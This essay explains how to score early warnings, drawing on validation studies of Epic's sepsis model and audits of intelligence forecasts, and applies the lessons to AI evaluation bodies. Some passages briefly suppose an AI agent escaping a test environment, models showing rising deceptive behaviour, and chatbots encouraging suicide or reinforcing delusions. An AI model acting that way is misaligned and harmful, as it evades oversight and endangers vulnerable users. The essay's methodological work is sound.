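The Epic Sepsis Model has been through most of these tests, with very different results. Its developer, Epic Systems, is an American company that supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals. The first version, released in 2018, was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted details about a patient and converts the total into a risk. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals installed the model.

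*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test at five Colorado hospitals by a team that included an Epic employee. The software had an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.62 for the score the hospitals already used. But it reached its alarm threshold a median of seven hours after staff had first drawn blood to measure lactate, a common test when doctors suspect sepsis. The software didn't run in the emergency departments, which may account for some of the delay.

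In 2021 a University of Michigan team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published a larger test, on almost 40,000 stays at their own hospital. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUROC of 0.63. The software raised an alarm for nearly one patient in five, but it caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

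Singh attributed the gap to how Epic defined sepsis, not to errors in its calculations. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said the company had built a model to predict sepsis "at the time it was recognized by clinicians". His team defined sepsis by clinical criteria instead.

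Epic defended the model through a spokesperson, who told TechTarget that it could identify patients up to four hours before clinicians did, and that in real use it would probably have caught 183 patients whom the staff might have missed. The Michigan team had itself counted these 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, whom the software had flagged and who had not received antibiotics promptly. Catching them would be valuable, but the software raised about 7,000 alarms, or 38 for each of these patients. Epic also objected to the alarm threshold the team had used. A different threshold would change the hit rate and the positive predictive value, but not the AUROC of 0.63.

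Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the same version on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. Among patients who had both an alarm and sepsis, the median lead time was 0 minutes, and half the alarms came after sepsis had begun.

The hit rate for the same alarms and patients depended on which alarms counted. It was 41.5% if an alarm at any point in the visit counted, and 14.7% if the sepsis had to follow within six hours of the alarm. But the 14.7% figure leaves out 1,703 patients with sepsis whose alarms came at the wrong time. Counting them as patients without a timely warning lowers the hit rate to 10%.

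### Repeating what the doctor already suspects

A lead time of zero suggests that the software was picking up the doctors' suspicions. In a hypothetical case, a doctor examines a feverish patient at 2:00, suspects sepsis, and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At 2:20 the software updates its score from the electronic record, and the antibiotic order, one of its inputs, pushes the score past the alarm threshold. At 2:55 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. Anyone comparing the alarm with the criteria will record a hit with 35 minutes of lead time, although the alarm came 20 minutes after the doctor's decision and partly because of it.

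Researchers call this label leakage because information about the answer is in the data used for the prediction. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the first version's accuracy came from this leakage. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. The software had scored these patients during their stays, so the researchers could change which scores they counted without running it again.

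They did the calculation three times. First they counted every score up to the patient's discharge, then only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and finally only those before any sign that staff had begun to act. The signs were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Hit rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
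| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The bottom row is no better than chance, and its positive predictive value of 5% is the base rate. Even the middle row, which shows the usual way of testing such software, overstates how well the software performed, because in 85% of the sepsis cases staff had ordered at least one of the four things before the criteria were met.

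Label leakage explains only part of the drop. Any model will do worse early in a stay, when the record contains less information. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, age and similar details but none of the doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that both causes contributed. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

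When the researchers ignored diagnostic tests and counted all scores up to the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was still only 0.55. This looser cutoff allows for cases where a doctor may order a lactate test as a precaution and an alarm an hour later might still speed up the antibiotics. A different study of the same version, reported by EHRIntelligence, found that clinicians had acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the software reached its more accurate thresholds.

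Evaluation bodies can repeat other people's suspicions in the same way. Their staff talk to developers' engineers and may test models under contract. Suppose a developer notices odd behaviour in a model and asks an outside body to investigate. The body publishes a warning three weeks before the public learns of an incident. The warning may be accurate and useful, but it isn't evidence that the body could have found the problem alone. To test that, scorers would have to adapt Kamran and colleagues' method and count only warnings issued before the developer first responded.

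### Why the second version did better

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, using scores from the months after each system switched to it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, which was still running silently on the same patients. When each site's threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the new version's positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26%, or roughly three to seven false alarms for every correct one.

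The new version also passed the test that the old one had failed. When the researchers moved the evident date back to the clinicians' first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Among the hits, the median lead over the clinicians ranged from 1.4 hours at one health system to 7.1 hours at another.

The improvement probably has several causes. Wong and colleagues thought that using antibiotics as a predictor and outcome labels that weren't clinical had weakened the first version, and Epic addressed such problems in the redesign. The company also replaced the weighted sum with a more flexible method that combines many decision trees, and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Because all four sites tuned the model, the study can't show how much tuning contributed.

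Michigan had the longest lead time of the sites, despite having the lowest AUROC. At Emory, in Atlanta, the AUROC was 0.90 but the median lead time was only 1.4 hours. Patients there typically met the sepsis criteria within four hours of arriving, so the software had little time to issue a warning first. A short lead time can reflect how quickly the events develop rather than a fault in the warnings.

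Some gaps in the study favour the software. The second version can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before one was available. These were 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses lowers the hit rate there from 60% to about 42%. The definition of sepsis also required a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated doesn't count as a miss. Because staff could see the alarms, some may have ordered cultures and antibiotics in response, which would help turn a false alarm into a hit.

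### Counting patients or counting alarms

Most of these figures treat each hospital stay as one case, however many times the software scored the patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with counting each prediction separately, using data from 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston, where the second version was running silently and without local tuning. The AUROC fell from 0.86 when counted per patient to 0.62 when counted per prediction, and the number of false alarms for every true one rose from 6 to 24.

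The difference comes from which scores each method uses. For a patient with sepsis, the per-patient method used the highest score in the eight hours before onset. For a patient without sepsis, it used the highest score of the whole stay. Suppose a patient sets off alarms on Monday and Tuesday, recovers somewhat, and develops sepsis on Thursday, an hour after another alarm. The per-patient method counts a hit and ignores the first two days, which is possible only because the time of onset is already known. The per-prediction method counts a hit on Thursday and false alarms on Monday and Tuesday, because no sepsis followed those alarms within eight hours.

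Length of stay also matters, because half the patients without sepsis left within five hours, which gave the software little time to raise a false alarm about them. Do and colleagues pointed out that the longer a patient stays, the higher the maximum score tends to be, by chance alone. Similarly, an evaluation body that comments on the same company every week for three years will have said something alarming shortly before almost any incident.

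Both methods have a use. A hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch can reasonably count per patient. A nurse who has to get up for every alarm needs to know how often an alarm will be worth answering. If only one in 25 is, the nurse may stop getting up, which hospitals call alert fatigue. Many hospitals respond by muting the software for some hours after each alarm, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53. They thought that early false alarms were silencing later correct ones.

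The size of the gap varies. Wong and colleagues also scored each prediction over a four-hour horizon. Their AUROC fell much less, to between 0.75 and 0.86, but the positive predictive value was only 2% to 4%.

AI warnings can be scored by counting problems or by counting statements. Suppose a body issues 30 statements about one developer and an incident follows the last of them. The body has one hit and no false alarms if the developer is the unit, but one hit and 29 false alarms if each statement is. A body that can choose the unit afterwards will choose the developer.

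### Early compared with what?

Whether the first version of the Epic model was early or late depended on what its testers compared it with, and the official onset of sepsis is a similarly uncertain point of comparison. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues gave 153 clinicians written accounts based on eight real cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the standard definition of sepsis. An alarm four hours before the official onset would have come, on average, three hours after they would have started treatment. The clinicians may have guessed from the survey that the patients had sepsis, which would have made them quicker to treat. Still, seven hours is longer than most of the lead times reported in the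 alarm studies.

Nobody can call a warning early until someone has chosen the date when the problem became evident. For AI incidents there are four main candidates, and they can be months apart. In the breach described in the first section, the developer's engineers discovered the problem on 10 May, an outside body issued a warning on 20 May, and the company announced the breach on 1 June. Suppose the agent first got out on 3 April, as logs later show, and independent specialists recognised the problem on 24 May from the model's public behaviour.

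| Evident date | In the example | Lead time of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| First occurrence | 3 April | −47 days |
| First internal observation | 10 May | −10 days |
| Expert recognition | 24 May | 4 days |
| Public disclosure | 1 June | 12 days |

The date of **first occurrence** is the right one for judging whether a warning could have prevented the harm altogether. That date is often hard to establish because the evidence may go unread in a log for months or may not exist. In hospitals, nobody observes the moment when sepsis begins, and all definitions of its onset are attempts to approximate that moment.

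The **first internal observation** corresponds to the doctor's first order in Kamran and colleagues' study. It is the best date for testing independent foresight, because a warning issued before the developer noticed anything can't be repeating the developer's suspicions. But outsiders usually depend on the developer to reveal this date, and the developer may prefer a later one. They also have to decide whether a sign in a log counts as an observation before anyone has noticed it.

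**Expert recognition** is the point at which competent specialists, given the evidence available at the time, would have called the situation a problem. This date suits slow developments that no company announces, such as a gradual rise in deceptive behaviour across many models. It is also the most exposed to hindsight bias, because somebody usually has to reconstruct it later. Such reconstruction is hard even in medicine, where *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance* says that deciding afterwards who had sepsis is inherently difficult.

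The date of **public disclosure** is the easiest to verify and the one that matters to people who depend on public information. But using it favors people who issue warnings. If a company waits six months to announce an incident, every warning issued before the announcement gains six months of lead time, including warnings from people who had heard about the incident privately.

The date of public disclosure is probably the best default for a register of warnings, because it is the only one of the four dates that outsiders can always check. When the date of the first internal observation comes out, the register should also give the lead time to that date. A body has to choose its preferred date before the outcome is known, because otherwise it could pick the one that gives the result it wants. The Houston figures of 10%, 14.7% and 41.5% show how much the choice can change the result.

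### Thousands of patients, a handful of incidents

The hospital studies are precise because they include more cases than any evaluation body can match. With 3,766 cases of sepsis, Kamran and colleagues estimated with 95% confidence that the hit rate before the first sign of treatment was between 19% and 22%. For the invented body in the first section, with six hits in eight breaches, the corresponding interval runs from about 35% to 97%, so the body could be missing most breaches or catching nearly all of them.

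Patients with sepsis are also much more alike than AI incidents are, so a single set of criteria, though disputed, can cover them. An agent that breaks out of a test environment, a chatbot that encourages a suicide and a model that helps someone build a weapon have little in common, and being good at predicting one may not help with the others. Even a sepsis alarm can be less accurate at some hospitals than at others. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, in which the first version of the Epic model did worse where sepsis was more common.

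The source of the warnings changes too. Epic's software applied the same formula to every patient until the company replaced it, and researchers then had to test the replacement from scratch. An AI evaluation body hires new staff, revises its methods and examines models that did not exist a year earlier, so its record from 2024 may not show how reliable its warnings are now.

A body can get a sample closer in size to the hospitals' by predicting smaller, more frequent events, such as whether each new model will break a specific rule during its first three months of use. Fifty such predictions a year would show within a few years whether the body can tell riskier models from safer ones. It is uncertain whether skill at predicting small failures carries over to large ones, and this could be settled only by testing predictions against large failures.

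## How have intelligence agencies audited their own warnings?

Intelligence agencies resemble an AI evaluation body more than hospitals do, because they warn of rare and dissimilar events, such as wars, coups and terrorist attacks, and mostly in prose. For much of their history, they examined their warnings only after something had gone badly wrong. More recently, researchers have scored some of their forecasts against what happened. The most detailed of these audits, in Canada, covered more than 1,500 forecasts.

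### Signals and noise

The classic study of a failed warning is Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor, which had influenced Fischhoff. Before December 1941, American officials had information pointing to a Japanese attack on the fleet, but also to other targets, including the Panama Canal. Japan then attacked Hawaii, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies, and left Panama and Siberia alone. According to History News Network, an investigator could only then concentrate on the reports about the fleet and dismiss those about the canal as noise. Wohlstetter wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". Reviewers who collect only the reports about the fleet will conclude that officials had plenty of warning, but if they also count the reports about Panama, they may conclude that officials had no good reason to think Hawaii was the more likely target.

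The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that some intelligence failures are unavoidable. He thought reorganising agencies couldn't prevent them, because evidence is ambiguous and leaders often dismiss correct estimates. His notes include an example from Israel, whose military command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when Egypt and Syria did attack. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had lost credibility by raising a false alarm in May, and he complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) describes Betts's view as a paradox, in which major failures are inevitable even though accurate signals are always in the system beforehand.

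Even if Betts is right, some agencies may fail less often than others, and only measurement can show which. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) found that many people in American intelligence resisted scoring forecasts. They preferred critical reviews of the analysis by experts, although research in other fields shows that people often draw measurably wrong lessons from such reviews.

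A bad measure can mislead as much as a bad review. Betts retold a story about a researcher who served at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Each year he rejected his worried colleagues' predictions of war, and he boasted of having been wrong only twice. At one forecast a year, he was right about 96% of the time, even though he missed both world wars.

### What "serious possibility" meant

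Intelligence forecasts can be scored only if it is clear what they mean. In March 1951 a US National Intelligence Estimate, the joint view of the country's intelligence agencies, called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official who had worked on the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the man, because he and his colleagues had thought the phrase meant much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

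The same thing happened before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. According to *Value of Precision* (2017), military planners put the chance of success at about 30%, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in their report to President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, said he had expected people to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

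Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a scale that tied five phrases to numbers. They wanted analysts to use "possible" only when they could not give odds, and never to strengthen it with words like "serious". Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, in the same issue of the CIA's journal, reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials. He counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of respondents chose a figure within 10 points of the most common answer.

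| Phrase | Kent's scale | Range agreed in Wark's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain(ly) | 87–99% | 80–100% |
| Probable, probably | 63–87% | 60–80% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | not asked |
| Probably not | 20–40% | 10–30% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | not asked |

"Probably" was a fairly clear word even without a scale. "Serious possibility" was still unclear, and Wark's graph of the answers shows a significant range of 25% to 95%. Respondents also disagreed about "might", "could" and "we believe", all of which are common in warnings.

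Kent hoped to see his scale printed in the back of every estimate. Some colleagues liked it, but others laughed or objected that it gave language a false precision, and he gave up. An introduction the CIA later added to Kent's essay says his efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail". But National Intelligence Council reports later carried a legend translating words into percentages, and a 2015 directive to American agencies defines "likely" as 55% to 80%. Readers can learn from a legend what the analyst meant, but only if they read it, and Kent already suspected that many readers would miss such distinctions. These scales have probably been more useful for scoring forecasts than for communicating them.

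### The Canadian audit

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied reports written between March 2005 and December 2011 by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which advises the Canadian government. The analysts gave their forecasts numerical probabilities as they wrote them, so nobody had to guess later what the words had meant.

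The analysts sorted their judgments into forecasts, conditional forecasts ("if X happens, then Y is likely") and explanations of past or current events, and their managers had the final say. For unconditional forecasts, they chose one of nine probabilities, from 0 in 10 to 10 in 10. For instance, they judged it "very unlikely", or 1 in 10, that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. The numbers appeared only in the internal versions of the reports, and readers elsewhere in government saw only the words.

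Two outside experts judged the outcomes of the forecasts. Each took a separate set, but both judged the same 50 as a check, and they agreed on 90% of those. If a report repeated a forecast, Mandel and Barnes counted it once, so an analyst could not get credit several times for the same insight. Many of the judgments were dropped during the study.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 |
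| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| With a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| With a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Scored | 1,514 |

The remaining 48 excluded forecasts were made by teams or lacked other data. In all, Mandel and Barnes could score 65% of the unconditional forecasts.

Those they scored were very good. In 94% of cases the analyst had been on the right side of 50%. The AUROC, the measure used for the hospital alarms, was 0.94, and the Brier score was 0.074. Mandel and Barnes split this score into three parts:

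Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by giving every event the base rate. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't, and calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. The Canadian forecasts scored 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074. The analysts eliminated about three-quarters of the uncertainty, compared with about a fifth for the best experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

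Senior analysts were somewhat better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 0.95 versus 0.91. Analysts did no worse at this on forecasts that mattered more to policy.

The forecasts' main fault was underconfidence. The stated probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by 12.7 percentage points, and were usually too close to 50%. Mandel and Barnes reduced the gap to 4.6 points by treating every 75% as 90%, every 25% as 10%, and so on along the scale. They tested this correction on the same forecasts they had fitted it to, so it might work less well on new ones. They advised other agencies to study their own records before copying it.

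Analysts were more underconfident on hard questions and on important ones, which suggests they were being careful where a mistake would do the most harm. Their training may encourage this. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* criticises agencies for warning analysts about overconfidence while virtually ignoring underconfidence. An underconfident organisation overstates remote dangers as well as understating likely ones. If it gives a 25% chance to disasters that happen 10% of the time, its readers will spend money on the wrong precautions.

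### Easy questions and missing ones

Replying to the Canadian audit in *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) pointed out that a good Brier score is easier to get when events are easy to predict, just as weather is easier to forecast in Phoenix than in St. Louis. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, meaning the analyst had given a probability of 0 or 10% to something that didn't happen, or 90% or 100% to something that did. Almost all the forecasts were for events less than a year ahead, while Tetlock's earlier experts had often forecast five years ahead or more.

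The published figures show roughly how much these near-perfect forecasts improve the overall score. If at least half the forecasts scored 0.01 or less, the others must have averaged about 0.14 or worse, nearly double the overall figure. An average of 0.14 is still much better than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%. But a near-perfect score doesn't prove that a question was easy, since a skilled analyst will earn many such scores on questions that puzzle other people.

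Mandel and Barnes had experts rate the difficulty of each forecast, and the experts called 55% of them "harder". Tetlock and Mellers replied, "Harder than what?" The experts also gave their ratings afterwards, when hindsight bias could make a surprise look hard and a quiet outcome look easy. Tetlock and Mellers imagined a question about whether Chinese and Japanese forces would clash fatally in the East China Sea by a given date. If the date passes without a clash, the question may seem easy in hindsight, even though one nervous junior officer could have changed the answer.

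Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, studied the problem again, using 3,622 forecasts, of which they could code 2,013. This time they translated the analysts' verbal probabilities into numbers. They again found very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence, and no support for the idea that easy topics were the main reason. Forecasts that the reports marked as key judgments were as accurate as the rest. This partly answers the objection, because analysts are unlikely to fill their key judgments with trivialities, though an important question can still be easy.

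The unscored forecasts raise a concern that is harder to dismiss. In the first audit, about 20% of the forecasts with numerical probabilities had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had described the event too loosely. To check whether leaving these out had made the analysts look more accurate than they were, Mandel and Barnes assigned each forecast a partial outcome of 0.25 if the event mostly hadn't happened, 0.5 if nobody could tell, and 0.75 if it mostly had. The Brier score rose only to 0.090. When they instead added the forecasts whose wording was too vague to translate into a probability, treating each as 50%, it rose to 0.097.

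Counting unclear outcomes as 0.5 is a more lenient check than it looks. A forecast of 90% gets a penalty of 0.16 under this method, but 0.81 if the event clearly did not happen. The method therefore can't show how a forecaster who was vague would have done with a clear forecast, though it does show that the missing forecasts were not necessarily very bad. An evaluation body that leaves a third of its warnings unscored should at least publish that fraction beside its results.

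### Reading probabilities into old reports

Most agencies have no archive of numerical probabilities, so an auditor has to infer them from the prose. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) tried this on 14 documents: nine from Stratfor and three from Jane's, both private companies, and two declassified National Intelligence Estimates. One Stratfor report used the phrase that had misled Kennedy, giving an Iranian cleric "a fair chance" of joining a powerful assembly.

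The researchers extracted 237 predicted events. At least three people read each document and estimated the probability it implied for each event, regardless of their own views. Readers could decline to answer, and the three who read all 14 documents all gave estimates for only 201 of the events. Other people, who had seen neither the documents nor these estimates, judged whether the events had happened and reached a usable verdict on 187. When two judges both gave a definite answer, they agreed only 79% of the time.

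Reviewers can disagree about both how likely a forecast made an event sound and whether the event happened. Three readers of a forecast about whether Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish militant group's safe haven in northern Iraq thought it implied chances of 70%, 30% and 50%. One judge then said that Turkey had eliminated the safe haven, and another said that it hadn't.

On average the inferred probabilities were within 11 points of the observed frequencies, which is good calibration. But they discriminated poorly between events that happened, which had an average inferred probability of 74%, and events that didn't, which had an average of 52%. Lehner and colleagues attributed this mainly to authors leaving out the obvious and preferring to describe what will probably happen, which puts most of the forecasts in a narrow band above 50%. That explanation is plausible, but it means the audit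 can't show how well these authors could tell likely events from unlikely ones.

The readers inferred the probabilities for 11 of the documents years after the events, when hindsight could have influenced their judgment. They inferred those for the other three at the start of the forecast period. Calibration was about the same in both groups, which Lehner and colleagues found encouraging. But the comparison is weak because the two groups of documents covered different years.

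A later American study had people infer probabilities from intelligence reports, then compared these with a prediction market, in which analysts trade on what they expect to happen. Mandel noted in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* that the inferred probabilities were strongly correlated with the readers' own opinions, so the readers may have been putting their own views into the text. An audit of this kind therefore scores a mixture of the writer's judgment and the reader's, and nobody can separate them afterwards. It can still be useful for old documents when nothing better exists, but an organisation can easily spare its future auditors this problem by writing down its probabilities today.

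### Giving everyone the same questions

In the Canadian audit, the analysts chose what to forecast. In a tournament, everyone gets the same questions, so nobody can get ahead by choosing easier ones, and the rules for judging the answers are set in advance. In the 2010s, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, sponsored a large forecasting tournament on world politics. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports on its first two years, in which 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events.

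Forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent over time. This matters for any register of warnings, because a good record is a reason to trust the next warning only if accuracy persists. In randomised experiments, the organisers also found that training in probability and working in teams improved accuracy. Rounding the forecasts to the coarser categories of a verbal scale made them systematically less accurate, so participants' numbers contained information that would have been lost in words like "likely".

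According to Tetlock and Mellers, whose group won the tournament, its best teams and the Canadian analysts had similar Brier scores over similar time frames. The comparison is shaky because, as they acknowledged, the two groups answered different questions. A Brier score also treats a missed war and a false alarm as equally bad if the forecasting errors are the same size, although, as they noted, an analyst whose only mistake was missing World War III shouldn't expect public praise.

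### What an AI evaluation body can borrow

The Canadian analysts' easiest practice to copy is giving each forecast a numerical probability on the day it is made. They did this for almost seven years while their readers still received reports in ordinary prose. An evaluation body that fears headlines about percentages could do the same. It could also follow Mandel and Barnes by using outside judges, having more than one judge score some of the cases, and reporting how many forecasts dropped out at each stage. Two or three evaluation bodies could also answer the same set of questions about each new model, as tournament participants do.

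Intelligence agencies often use secret evidence to predict public events, such as an election or a war, so outsiders can eventually see what happened even if they never see the forecast. A warning about AI may be public while the outcome stays inside a company, so its judges may depend on the developer to tell them that anything occurred, whereas the judges in Canada could follow events from outside. Both fields also have to deal with warnings that change the outcome, since an adversary may cancel an attack and a developer may fix a flaw.

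AI bodies also have fewer comparable questions to score. Fifteen Canadian analysts produced about 220 scorable forecasts a year on the Middle East and Africa, where the same countries repeatedly had elections, ceasefires and crises. AI models are replaced much faster than countries, and serious AI incidents are rarer than political events in those regions.

Conditional forecasts may be the largest obstacle. They made up 15% of the Canadian judgments, and Mandel and Barnes left them out. Warnings about AI are often conditional, for example that a model will help attackers if its developer releases it without stronger safeguards. If the developer then adds the safeguards, the condition is never met, and the Canadian method cannot score the warning.

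## How must a warning be written so that it can be scored?

Whoever writes a warning largely decides whether it can be scored. When the Canadian analysts described an event too loosely, the judges could not fix that years later.

Suppose an evaluation body warns that "advanced AI agents could soon cause serious security incidents." The body could quote this warning after almost any incident, and nobody could ever show that it was wrong. To make the warning scoreable, the body has to specify the system, the event, a severity threshold, a deadline, a probability, the evidence it relied on, the resolution rule and its source, the adjudicator, and what would count against the warning.

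### From a vague sentence to a scoreable one

"Advanced AI agents" might mean one company's latest model or every agent on the market. An organization that doesn't specify which it means can claim a hit when any agent misbehaves. Naming one model fixes this, but developers replace models so quickly that the warning may soon be out of date. The alternative is to define a class of systems that don't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes an experiment on p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. On 25 March 2026, after a trial run on 14 existing models, the researchers committed to testing mid-tier conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that were released after that date and listed on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. They excluded mini and special-purpose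 versions. Six models later qualified, and the researchers couldn't have picked them for convenience because none existed when they wrote the rule.

The event must be something an outsider could observe. "Security incident" could cover anything from a stolen password to a blackout, whereas "an agent enters another organisation's computers without permission" describes something that either happened or didn't. If the warning applies only under some condition, such as a release without stronger safeguards, the body should define that condition just as carefully and say that the warning lapses if nobody meets it.

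A threshold, such as $1 million in losses, prevents most arguments about whether an incident was "serious". A low threshold can be as bad as none, because small incidents are so common that a warning of one would come true anyway.

A warning that a problem will appear "soon" can be scored as a hit if the problem appears, but never as a false alarm, because it has no deadline. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar limits for auditors' findings about AI companies. Each finding would list its assumptions and expire automatically when they no longer hold.

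A warning that something "could" happen needs to give a probability, because people interpret such words differently, as Sherman Kent found with "serious possibility". The evidence behind the warning doesn't affect whether it comes true, but it helps scorers decide how much credit to give. If the only evidence was a remark by one of the developer's engineers, the body that issued the warning was passing on somebody else's suspicion. If the warning came true but relied on a test that later turned out to be faulty, the body was probably lucky.

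The resolution rule must specify which sources the adjudicator should check and how to score the warning if they show nothing. If the only source is the developer's own incident reports, the lack of a report could mean that no incident happened or that the company didn't disclose it. The body that issues the warning should decide in advance which of these it will assume. It should also name an adjudicator, preferably someone from outside, so that it doesn't end up judging its own warning.

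A resolution rule settles only the final verdict, so a warning should also say what earlier evidence would count against it. For example, a body may expect trouble because agents did well on a hacking test, and then find that the next three models do worse on it. If the body wrote down beforehand that such results would weaken its case, readers can expect it to lower its probability. Otherwise, it can more easily find a reason to say the danger has grown anyway.

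With these additions, the core of the warning might read: "There is a 20% chance that by 31 December 2027 an agent made by one of five listed companies will enter another organisation's computers without permission and cause losses of at least $1 million." This wording is specific enough to score the body's forecast against what happens.

### A psychiatrist's warning about chatbots

In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Generate Delusions in Individuals Prone to Psychosis?* He had experimented with ChatGPT and had what he later called a "gut feeling" that it could be risky for people prone to psychosis, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. He knew of no confirmed cases. He illustrated the danger with invented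 patients, including one who stays up all night with a chatbot, devises a plan to save the planet and emails it to Al Gore.

Few people seem to have read the editorial until newspapers began reporting such cases in 2025. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the editorial's monthly views rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June. Dolan wrote in the subtitle that it appeared Østergaard "was right".

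He was early, with a lead time of about 22 months when measured against the public attention of June 2025. It is harder to say exactly what he was right about, because the editorial was never meant as a scoreable forecast. The table compares the editorial with an invented version that a register could have accepted. The 70% probability is also invented, because nobody can infer one from his text.

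| Part | The 2023 editorial | A registered version |
|---|---|---|
| System | Generative AI chatbots such as ChatGPT | Any chatbot based on a large language model and open to the public |
| Event | Delusions in people prone to psychosis | Delusions that begin or worsen while a chatbot endorses them, in someone with a mental illness or a family history of severe mental illness |
| Threshold | None | One patient admitted to hospital |
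| Deadline | None | 31 August 2026 |
| Probability | No figure | 70% |
| Evidence | His own use of chatbots, and argument | The same, with a statement that he knew of no confirmed cases |
| Resolution rule and source | None | A peer-reviewed report by clinicians who have read the chats |
| Adjudicator | None | Two psychiatrists from outside his university |
| What would count against it | Not stated | No such report by the deadline |

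The editorial did specify the two most important things, the kind of system and the kind of harm. It also named the people at risk, but gave no way to recognise them. The definition in the right-hand column comes from a later editorial, *Chatbots and delusions*, in which Østergaard (2025) advised people with a mental illness or a family history of severe mental illness to be very careful with chatbots.

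The registered version would have come true in December 2025, 28 months after the editorial, when clinicians in the United States published a report on a 26-year-old woman who needed hospital treatment for delusions, including a belief that she could communicate with her dead brother. The clinicians had read her chats, in which ChatGPT appeared to reinforce these ideas. She was taking medication for depression, so she met the definition of a person at risk. If the deadline had been one year earlier, in August 2025, the same warning would have been a false alarm, even though newspapers had already reported many such cases.

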